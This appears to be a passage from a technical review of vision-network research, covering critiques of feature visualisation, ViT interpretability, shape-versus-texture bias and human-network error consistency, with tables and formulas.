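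Optimised images helped people less than photographs did in every network where Zimmermann and colleagues tried them, and in the harder version they were almost useless. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, suggest a reason. They made an optimised image for each output unit of InceptionV1, because each of these units is known to stand for one class. They then compared the activity that this image produced in every earlier layer with the activity produced by photographs of the same class. On a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 the similarity between photographs of the same class, the optimised images scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network. Similarity rose only in the last third.

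Geirhos and colleagues also showed that optimised images can be misleading. They added a small circuit that distinguished photographs from optimised images and sent the two along different paths through the network. They could then make the visualisations show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while top-1 accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on the method. Someone who knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations can always guess the midpoint and never be wrong by more than half the range. Seeing the two images that produce these extremes does not improve this guarantee, because another unit with the same extremes for the same images can respond quite differently to all others. The proof does not show how informative the images usually are. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. This criticism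 does little to weaken the case for curve detectors, which also rests on photographs, drawings and the network's weights.

### Six vision transformers compared

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the forced-choice test. A participant can rule out one photograph because it resembles the nine images that don't excite the unit, without knowing what does. To measure how much this helps, the researchers repeated the test but replaced the nine most exciting images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry little information. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, a CNN, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a transformer.

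ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own, so their order reverses. The correction is too small to show that newer networks are much clearer, but it means small differences between networks on the old test are unreliable.

Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks and used them on six vision transformers. Two were supervised classifiers, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B. The other four, each about the size of ViT-B, were foundation models, which learn from very large collections without class labels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with text.

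To avoid studying units that respond to several different things, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each network, with ten times as many features as the layer had units. They picked 559 ImageNet photographs from different categories and, for each photograph, took the three features that contributed most to the network's answer. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network.

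In both tasks, participants saw an optimised image for a feature, nine photographs that strongly excited it, and heatmaps of where it was active in each photograph. In the "where" task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. The team scored each click by its rank on the new photograph's heatmap, from 0 for the coldest pixel to 100 for the hottest, scaled so that a spot of average heat scores 50. They call the result localizability.

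In the "what" task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team used a separate model that compares text with images to score each description's plausibility, or how well it matched the regions where the feature was most active. Mismatched descriptions scored about 0.19. The team also measured how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed. They recruited about 440 people and analysed 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the attention checks.

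| | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored 86 for localizability, compared with 71 to 80 for the four foundation models, and also scored higher than they did on plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 scored lowest on localizability and agreement.

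The size of the gap depends partly on the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, ViT-B was still first with 73.8, but DINOv3 had 72.4 and CLIP 72.2, both ahead of ViT-S. It is fairly certain that ViT-B's features are easier to locate than those of DINOv2 and SigLIP. Its lead over DINOv3 and CLIP is less certain on this task, though it also leads them on the written descriptions.

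The autoencoders are another possible source of error. When the team retrained each one from a different random start, only about half the features of CLIP and DINOv3 reappeared, compared with 80% for ViT-B. Restricting the analysis to features that reappeared changed each network's localizability by at most 3.3 points, so this instability does not explain the overall pattern.

Among the six networks studied, the more capable ones did not have clearer features. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and localizability was −0.48, which was not significant, and neither were the correlations for other visual tasks. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is largely independent of performance, but six networks are too few to establish that. The correlations for classification and for dividing a scene into its objects were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so the study could have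 missed a real trade-off between performance and clarity.

Two other properties did predict interpretability. One was locality, which is how strongly a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. Its correlation was 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The correlation with localizability is hard to interpret because locality and the click scores were both calculated from the same kind of heatmap. Agreement between written descriptions isn't calculated from heatmaps, so its correlation with locality is better evidence that people understand concentrated features more easily. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which may be why it did so much better than DINOv2.

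The other predictor of interpretability was how well a network's similarity structure matched people's judgements about broad categories. The correlations were about 0.85 on one dataset but weaker and non-significant on another. Agreement with people about fine visual differences did not predict interpretability, and neither did relying on the same image regions as people. With so few networks, locality and broad similarity may just occur together, so the study doesn't show which one matters.

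### Naming a feature and using it

These experiments test whether people can say what a feature is, but not whether they use it to recognise things. People don't need grass to recognise a dog or a cow, yet anyone could name Zeiler and Fergus's grass unit after seeing the right pictures. The unit would probably also score well in the "where" task, since grass is easy to point to.

People may also use features that they can't name. Nobody notices the responses of individual cells in their own visual cortex, and neuroscientists had to record from such cells to learn what excites them. A network's feature could therefore resemble one in the brain and still baffle participants in an experiment. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. The low scores are consistent with that, but we would also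 expect them if some of the features resembled ones that people use and can't describe.

Two kinds of evidence suggest that curve detectors are human-like. People can name what the detectors respond to, and animals have cells that respond to curves. For most features in the later layers, researchers have only the first kind of evidence. Colin and colleagues chose features that contribute to the network's answers, so they know that the network uses them. To find out whether people use them too, an experimenter has to change those features in an image and see whether people's answers change along with the network's.

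## Shape against texture in the cue-conflict experiment

The best-known experiment comparing the features people and networks use to recognize objects tests whether they rely on shape or surface texture. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always identified these pictures by shape (cat), while the networks usually identified them by texture (elephant).

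### Making a cat with elephant skin

The pictures come from style transfer, a method that uses a trained CNN to combine two images. The method starts with a photograph of a cat and a patch of elephant skin, and adjusts the pixels of a third image x until it resembles the cat in one respect and the skin in another. Let Fᵢₚ(x) be the activity of unit i at position p in some layer. To keep the cat's shape, the method makes F(x) similar to F(cat) at every position. To copy the skin, it matches a different quantity,

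Gᵢⱼ(x) = Σₚ Fᵢₚ(x) · Fⱼₚ(x),

which is large when units i and j tend to be active in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, G records which small patterns occur together but not where in the image they occur. The finished picture has the cat's contours, with elephant skin over everything, including the background. A ResNet-50 network that had labelled the plain photograph "tabby cat" labelled this one "Indian elephant", with a probability of 64%.

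Geirhos and colleagues used 16 categories: five animals (cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants), five vehicles (cars, trucks, bicycles, boats and airplanes) and six household objects (chairs, clocks, bottles, knives, ovens and keyboards). For each category, they collected ten photographs of objects and three textures. Many man-made objects have no distinctive surface, so for these the "texture" was a photograph of many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles. The team kept only photographs and textures that all four of their networks named correctly. They then made 1,280 combinations, 1,200 of which mixed two categories.

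Ten people viewed the combined pictures in a dark cabin. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise, and the viewer then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The noise cuts short further visual processing, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. The team told viewers there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the team grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes into the same 16 categories.

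The score, called shape bias, is

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where n_shape counts the answers that match the picture's shape and n_texture those that match its texture. People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16, another CNN of the period, 17.2%.

The formula leaves out the many answers that match neither cue. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, repeated the test with a ResNet-50 and got a shape bias of 21.4%, but only 65.8% of the network's answers matched either cue. The network therefore gave the shape's category for about 14% of the pictures, the texture's for 52% and another category for 34%.

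Geirhos and colleagues checked several other explanations. They asked ten more people to ignore the shapes and click on the textures, but these people still often chose the shape. Deeper, wider and more compressed networks also favoured texture, as did a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

### Earlier evidence for and against shape

Two years earlier, Kubilius and colleagues had reached their more favourable conclusion about shape partly from silhouettes, which have no texture. A network that recognises silhouettes must be able to use shape, but it might not rely on shape when texture is also available. The two results are therefore compatible, because a network can represent shape and still classify by texture when the two conflict. Burgert and colleagues cite two studies that found shape information in the deeper layers of networks that did not consistently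 use it to classify.

It is uncertain how well networks recognize objects from shape alone. Geirhos and colleagues also tested silhouettes and edge drawings, and their networks did much worse on them than people did. But the networks had trained only on natural photographs, so they may have done worse because the images were unfamiliar. For this reason, the team designed the cue-conflict pictures to look more natural.

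Other researchers had already found reasons to doubt that networks need an object's whole shape. Brendel and Bethge built BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small windows of the image and can't relate distant parts, such as a dog's head and tail, to each other. Geirhos and colleagues report their top-5 accuracy on ImageNet as 70.0% with windows 9 pixels across, 80.3% with 17 pixels and 86.4% with 33 pixels. The ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%. A 33-pixel window covers about 2% of the image, so small patches are enough for most of the task. These results don't show that an ordinary ResNet-50 relies on small patches, since it can also use larger structures.

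Baker and colleagues (2018) tested ordinary networks more directly by filling the silhouette of one object with the texture of another. The networks favoured the texture, and the researchers concluded that networks do not classify by global shape, meaning the overall arrangement of an object's contours. Networks could still use local shape, such as the curve of a wheel or the point of an ear. A network that recognises silhouettes by such details would seem sensitive to shape in one experiment and insensitive to it in another.

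### Training on images with useless textures

If networks favour texture because ImageNet rewards it, different training images should change the preference. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. In the new dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, a dog might have the brushstrokes of a seascape, so its texture no longer helps identify its class. BagNets did badly on it. The one with 9-pixel windows reached a top-5 accuracy of only 10.0%, even after training on the stylised images.

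A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%, so the texture preference is not a fixed property of CNNs. The team used different style-transfer methods for the training and test images, so the network could not simply have learned to ignore the quirks of one method.

Geirhos and colleagues also argued that relying on shape makes networks better in general. Their results support this less clearly than the paper's title suggests:

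| ResNet-50 trained on | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Object detection score | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The second network, with a shape bias of 81%, was no better than the first at detecting objects or, overall, on the standard set of corrupted images, although it did much better with some kinds of noise. The improvements came from training on both datasets. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later reported a shape bias of 22.9% for the fourth network and 22.2% for the ordinary one. The fourth network is the best of the four at ImageNet and at detection, so those gains can't come from a stronger preference for shape on this test. More varied training images are a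 simpler explanation.

Geirhos and colleagues also reported that what the network learned from stylised images transferred well to ordinary photographs, with a top-5 accuracy of 82.6%. But they explain in their appendix that the network started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so some of this accuracy may come from that earlier training.

### Texture in the background

In the cue-conflict pictures, the texture covers the whole image and the shape only part of it. Wolff and Wolff suspected that this gives texture an unfair advantage. They replaced everything outside the object with white and tested the same ResNet-50 without retraining it. Its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 66.3%. When they also shrank the object to half its size, shape bias reached 87.7%.

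After the first change, the network gave the shape's category for about 44% of the pictures, up from 14%. The total share of answers matching either cue changed little, so the network was naming more shapes and not just fewer textures. The second change is harder to interpret because shrinking an object also blurs its surface, and more answers then matched neither cue.

In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) reached a similar result with a test adapted from research on children. In the children's version, experimenters show a child an object, call it a "dax", and ask which of two other objects is also a dax. From about the age of two, children tend to choose an object of the same shape over one of the same colour or texture. Tartaglini and colleagues gave networks three pictures: a reference, one that shared its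 shape and one that shared its texture. They recorded the activity of the layer before the output and counted a shape choice when the activity for the reference was closer to that for the shape match than to that for the texture match.

With the original backgrounds, only 2% of the choices made by a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels matched shape. This rose to slightly above 50% as the team faded the background to white. A vision transformer and CLIP reached 70% to 80%. The preference for shape remained when the team moved the objects to random positions, so it did not depend on the two shapes overlapping exactly.

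An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also strongly preferred shape, so a high score on the test doesn't require any knowledge of objects. Part of the score may reflect simple properties of white backgrounds and dark outlines.

Both studies show that the 22% figure depends heavily on how experimenters build the pictures. Neither tested people on the altered versions, but people's shape score was already 95.9% and could hardly have risen much. An ordinary ResNet-50, at 66%, is still well below that.

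### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object to testing networks on images whose shape and texture conflict. A network may label a cat with elephant skin "elephant" because the skin is the most prominent thing in the picture, yet still recognise an ordinary cat whose fur has been smoothed away. They also note that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased people towards choosing by shape.

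They instead weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph and measured how much accuracy was left. They disrupted global shape by cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces were about 37 pixels across. They weakened texture with a filter that averages each pixel with similar neighbours, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people saw the images under the same time limits as in 2018, but answered by clicking on written category names.

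The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that remained after each change.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
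| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed from the images, but only 28% when the images were cut up and shuffled to destroy local shapes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it relies mainly on texture, because shuffling leaves the surface patterns inside each piece intact. People were also most sensitive to local shape, but far less so than ResNet-50. CLIP came closest to people on the first three changes. On colour, only EfficientNet, a CNN like ResNet-50, came closer.

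The comparison between texture and shape is less even than it looks in the table. Burgert and colleagues found that the filter leaves about 52% of the texture, while shuffling with the 6 × 6 grid leaves about 18% of the edge structure. A stronger filter might have lowered the network's accuracy more, but it would also have damaged the shapes. Texture also seems to matter more for finer distinctions. When the researchers tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it kept on average 62% of its accuracy after the filter and 24% after shuffling. Local shape was still the more important cue for 88% of the classes.

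Shuffling also adds straight lines where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, the team drew the same lines on intact photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 54%, compared with 7% after shuffling. The lines explain about half of the loss at that grid size, and the disrupted shapes explain most of the rest. With a 4 × 4 grid, accuracy was 81% with the lines alone and 55% after shuffling.

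The choice of photographs could also affect the ranking. Burgert and colleagues mostly used the ones that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, which are probably unusually clear and rich in cues. Losing texture may reduce a network's accuracy less on such photographs than on typical ones. Choosing images by human confidence, or at random, would show whether the ranking changes.

The experiment scored networks more strictly than people. A network's answer counted only if it had a probability above 50%, while a person's click counted however unsure the person was. Accepting the most probable answer instead raised the ordinary ResNet-50's score for local shape from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's from 65% to 75%, close to the human figure. The ordinary ResNet-50 differs greatly from people under either rule, but the threshold may partly explain CLIP's lead over the best CNNs. With 20 participants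 and five versions of each photograph, only about four people saw each version. That is enough to establish a gap of 49 points, but not to rank networks that are within a few points of people.

### Whether people can read the textures

Kim and colleagues tested the cue-conflict pictures by asking 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each one. People got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. They also agreed with one another less about textures (0.29) than about shapes (0.73), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

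People may therefore have chosen shape so consistently in 2018 partly because they could not tell what many of the textures were. This would also explain why people told to go by texture still often chose the shape. But a ResNet-50 gave the texture's category for about 52% of the pictures, more often than Kim and colleagues' participants did when asked directly for the texture. Style transfer copies the statistics of a CNN's own units, so it may preserve the patterns that CNNs recognise and lose others that people need. If so, the experiment found a real difference between people and networks, but the difference is as much in which textures each can identify as in which cue each prefers.

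Kim and colleagues also criticise the score for measuring only the relative proportions of shape and texture answers. A network that names 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that names 80% and 20%. They also object that the score considers only 16 categories, so a network can get credit for an answer it would not have given from the full list of 1,000. When they used the full list, the average share of correct shape answers across the networks they tested fell from 20% to 4%, and the share of texture answers fell from 30% to 21%.

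Their replacement, called REFINED-BIAS, tests each cue separately. Shape images show white contours on black, for ten categories with distinctive forms, such as hourglasses. Texture images show rearranged patches from inside the object, for ten other categories with distinctive surfaces, such as cheetahs. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. The score for each cue is

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1/rᵢ,

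where N is the number of images and rᵢ is the rank of the correct class among all of the network's scores for image i. A correct first guess earns 1 point, a correct second guess 0.5 and a class in hundredth place 0.01. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so on this test it has no clear preference.

The new test also has weaknesses. White contours on black are as unfamiliar to a network as the drawings that Geirhos and colleagues moved away from, although the networks handled the contours fairly well. Because shape and texture come from different categories, the test can't show which cue determines a network's answer when one object has both. When Kim and colleagues included categories without a distinctive shape or texture, most of the differences between training methods disappeared. They also judged the test partly by whether it gave the results they expected,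 for example that training on stylised images increases shape preference. That check is reasonable, but it makes the test weaker evidence for those expectations.

### What changes a network's score

Kim and colleagues' March 2026 measurements include scores on the original cue-conflict pictures for many ImageNet-trained networks. The table lists some of these scores beside the new sensitivities. CMT-B combines convolution with a transformer's exchange of information between image patches.

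| | Shape bias, 2018 pictures (%) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 29 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| CMT-B | 30 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| InceptionV3 | 50 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50, a newer training recipe | 20 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 37 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
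| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Changing the training images, known as augmentation, can have a large effect on shape bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) raised it by augmenting ImageNet, and Tartaglini and colleagues mention blur and colour changes as examples that work. Newer training recipes for ResNet-50 mix pairs of photographs or blank out regions. In eight such recipes, shape bias stayed between 19% and 22%, but sensitivity to shape rose from 0.56 to between 0.75 and 0.85. Sensitivity to texture also rose, so the ratio did not change. This fits Burgert and colleagues' finding that modern training more than doubled the accuracy a ResNet-50 keeps when local shapes in the images are disrupted.

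Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to mislead it, produced the highest shape bias in the table, but it also made the network less sensitive to both shape and texture. The high shape bias alone therefore doesn't show that the network learned to see shapes as people do.

Making a network deeper raises its shape bias slightly, from 24% for ResNet-18 to 29% for ResNet-152, with a dip at ResNet-50. The effects of much larger training sets and of language are harder to separate, since networks that learn from captions usually also learn from far more images. Two of three OpenCLIP networks, which are open versions of CLIP, showed no significant preference for either cue on the original pictures, but all three preferred shape on the new test. So did three DINOv2 networks, which learn without captions. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, DeiT came within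 three points of CLIP on local shape after training on ImageNet alone. Language supervision may help, but networks can learn to prefer shape without it.

### What is left of texture bias

Several groups have replicated the original observation, and an ordinary ResNet-50 chooses the texture category in about four out of five cue-conflict pictures where it gives either the shape or the texture answer. The broader claim that CNNs recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture is much weaker, because a network that relied only on surface patterns should not lose most of its accuracy when 37-pixel pieces of a photograph are shuffled.

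But this doesn't mean that the network uses whole shapes. A BagNet with 33-pixel windows can't use global shape at all, yet shuffling would probably make its accuracy collapse too. A 33-pixel window fits inside a 37-pixel piece in only 5 × 5 = 25 of the 37 × 37 = 1,369 positions where it could start, so shuffling would put a seam through about 98% of the windows. Burgert and colleagues' result is what we would expect from a network that relies on patterns a few dozen pixels across, such as an eye or part of a wheel.

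The two sides also define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a row of bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has an outline, which Burgert and colleagues would count as local shape. Both sets of results suggest that ordinary ImageNet CNNs depend heavily on local detail, whether it is called texture or local shape.

People also use local detail, and they kept nearly all their accuracy when the global arrangement was broken into nine pieces. They stood out in these experiments because they could lose almost any one cue and still recognise the object. Newer networks cope with losing a cue much better than older ones, though how much better depends on their training. The cues a network relies on also depend on training. Burgert and colleagues found that the same ResNet-50 design relied more on texture when trained on satellite images and more on colour when trained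 on medical ones.

The 2018 experiment is a fairly direct counterexample to the argument from accuracy. People and networks both named almost all of the original photographs correctly, but gave opposite answers when shape and texture disagreed. Even a network that chose shape as often as people do might not choose it on the same pictures.

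## Whether people and networks misclassify the same images

People and networks can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes, so researchers also show them the same images and compare their answers image by image. If people and a network represent images similarly, they should tend to get the same ones wrong.

The approach comes from research on hearing. In 1964, David Green argued that a theory of perception should predict people's responses to individual stimuli and not just their average accuracy. He expected accuracy to become a poor way to judge such theories as they improved.

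### Measuring shared errors

Counting the images that two observers both get wrong isn't enough, because inaccurate observers share many errors by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters. Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

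p_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency compares this with the observed agreement, p_obs:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

A value of 0 means the observers agree as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they agree on every image.

Suppose one observer is right on 90 of 100 images and the other on 80. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which includes two images that both observers get wrong. If they actually both get five images wrong, they agree on 80 images in total, and κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23.

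κ can reach 1 only if both observers are equally accurate. Even if the second observer misclassified all ten images that the first did, κ would be only 0.62, because the second would also misclassify ten others.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more intuitive meaning. If one of two equally accurate observers copies the other's result on a share c of the images and answers independently on the rest, they agree on all the copied images and on a share p_exp of the others. Their observed agreement is then p_obs = c + (1 − c)p_exp, and putting this into the formula gives κ = c. A κ of 0.3 is therefore what we would see if one observer copied the other on 30% of the images.

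The measure does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a network mistakes the same cat for an oven, it counts them as agreeing.

### Ten people and sixteen networks

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to the ten people from the 2018 experiment on shape and texture and compared them with 16 CNNs trained on ImageNet. The people had seen 160 silhouettes, 160 edge drawings and the cue-conflict pictures. The researchers counted an answer to a cue-conflict picture as correct if it matched the shape.

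On these pictures, error consistency was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. AlexNet, from 2012, scored slightly higher than ResNet-50, at 0.080. The networks agreed far more with one another than with people, and in all three experiments consistency was higher between networks than between people. The highest value, 0.793 on edge drawings, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, although one has 121 layers and the other 18.

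Imitating the brain's wiring didn't make a network's errors more like people's. The network CORnet-S has recurrent connections, which let activity pass through the same units repeatedly, as it does in the visual cortex. Its designers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. But its error consistency was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

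More accurate networks did not generally make more human-like errors. ImageNet accuracy was unrelated to error consistency with people on cue-conflict pictures and edge drawings. The relation was positive for silhouettes and negative for ordinary ImageNet photographs. The photograph result comes from only two people, and both they and the networks were about 96% accurate on those images.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies. But some of the low κ values were almost inevitable. On average, people named the shape in 78% of the cue-conflict pictures and ResNet-50 in 18%. With that gap in accuracy, κ can't be higher than about 0.12, so the observed 0.068 is more than half of the possible maximum. On edge drawings, people were 87% accurate and ResNet-50 was 14% accurate, so the maximum is about 0.05. These results mostly repeat the finding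 that networks were bad at recognising such images by shape.

Silhouettes are a better test because people correctly named 75% of them and ResNet-50 named 54%, so κ could have reached about 0.55. The silhouette experiment was also the only one in which more accurate networks made more human-like errors.

The same caution applies to networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylised images. The network with a shape bias of 81% had an error consistency of 0.195 with people on cue-conflict pictures, almost three times that of ResNet-50. Some of this increase is probably because the network named more shapes correctly, which raises the maximum possible error consistency.

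### People, monkeys and networks

Lapses of attention and lucky guesses make any two observers seem less alike than they are. Rajalingham and colleagues reduced this noise in 2018 by pooling the answers of many observers. They tested 1,472 people, five macaque monkeys and several CNNs on 2,400 images of 24 objects. In each trial, the observer saw an image briefly and chose which of two objects it had shown.

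The networks predicted quite well which pairs of objects people and monkeys tended to confuse, but none adequately predicted which images of the same object people and monkeys would find hard. For example, a network may confuse dogs with bears about as often as people do, but in different photographs. A comparison that only counts confusions between categories would not show this difference.

Pooling also removes real differences between people, so the two methods can give different results for the same network. Geirhos and colleagues note that CORnet-S scored well on the pooled measure but was no closer to individual people than an ordinary ResNet-50.

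### Seventeen kinds of altered image

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, made a much larger comparison. They used 17 sets of out-of-distribution images, which differ in kind from the photographs that ordinary ImageNet networks train on. Five sets contained sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict pictures and photographs in the style of paintings. The other twelve contained photographs altered in other ways, such as by adding noise, lowering the contrast or rotating the image. Ninety people classified the images in a total of 85,120 trials, with the same 16 categories and brief exposure as in the 2018 experiment.

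The team compared these people with 52 networks, 24 of which were ordinary CNNs trained on ImageNet. The others included vision transformers, networks trained without labels, adversarially trained networks and networks trained on up to 940 million images. The table shows some of their results, averaged over the 17 sets.

| | Training images | Accuracy (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
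| Noisy Student (CNN) | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.169 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3 | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.281 |
| SWSL (CNN) | 940 million | 69.8 | 0.237 |
| BiT-M, ResNet-101 | 14 million | 67.2 | 0.252 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.3 million | 50.1 | 0.240 |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4 | 0.165 |

The best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets. ViT-L was more accurate than people overall, and Noisy Student was much more accurate. People might have done better with more time to look.

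Networks did not catch up in the same way on error consistency. Noisy Student was the most accurate network, but its errors were hardly more human-like than AlexNet's. The strongest adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy but made its errors more like people's.

On the sets of sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred photographs, people were generally more accurate than networks, and a network's accuracy almost perfectly predicted how human-like its errors were. On the other twelve sets, where the best networks were more accurate than people, more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors.

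Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can be, which may explain part of this pattern. A network that is much less accurate than people can get a higher κ just because its accuracy approaches theirs. Once it is more accurate than people, further gains widen the gap and lower the maximum κ. If people recognise 60% of some noisy images and a network recognises 90%, κ can't exceed 0.29, however similar their strategies. Klein and colleagues warn that this can make a network look less human-like merely because it is more accurate. This limit is unlikely to explain the whole gap in consistency, since the 52 networks covered a wide range of accuracies and none came close to human consistency on those twelve sets.

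### Which training made errors more human-like

Across 52 networks, Geirhos and colleagues found that larger training sets and the transformer design both predicted more human-like errors. Training without labels made no significant difference by itself. On sketches, the errors of CLIP and SWSL were more similar to people's errors than to those of standard networks, which had not been true of any earlier network.

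CLIP made the most human-like errors overall. Its large training set can't be the whole explanation, since Noisy Student was trained on almost as many images and did badly. Better labels were another possible explanation, but when a ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet photographs relabeled by CLIP, its errors were not much more like people's. Training to match images with text was not enough either, because a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 did poorly on most of the image sets. Combining this training with a transformer seemed to matter, though the experiments don't show why.

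The training images also help to explain why networks agree so much with one another. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts. If so, the errors of two different designs trained on ImageNet should be more alike than those of one design trained on two different sets of images. To test this, they compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with VGG-16, also trained on ImageNet, and with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

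| Error consistency of ResNet-50 with | Sketches | Stylised images | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same training images | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, stylised training images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The prediction held for all five sets, though only narrowly for silhouettes. Stylised training also changes a network's accuracy on some of these images, which by itself would lower κ, so the table probably overstates the effect of the training images. Still, the results fit the view that training data has more influence than network design over which images a network gets wrong.

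### How certain the numbers are

Error consistency (κ) is hard to measure on easy images. If two observers each make 8 errors on 160 images and have one error in common, κ is 0.08. If they have two in common, it is 0.21, so a single image can more than double the score. If one observer makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the other does.

Until recently, researchers often reported κ without saying how uncertain it was. Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They took an experiment's images, drew the same number from them at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated κ. They repeated this thousands of times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5 and 400 images, this range was about 0.2 wide. That is roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in the 2021 study, where most conditions had between 160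 and 640 images.

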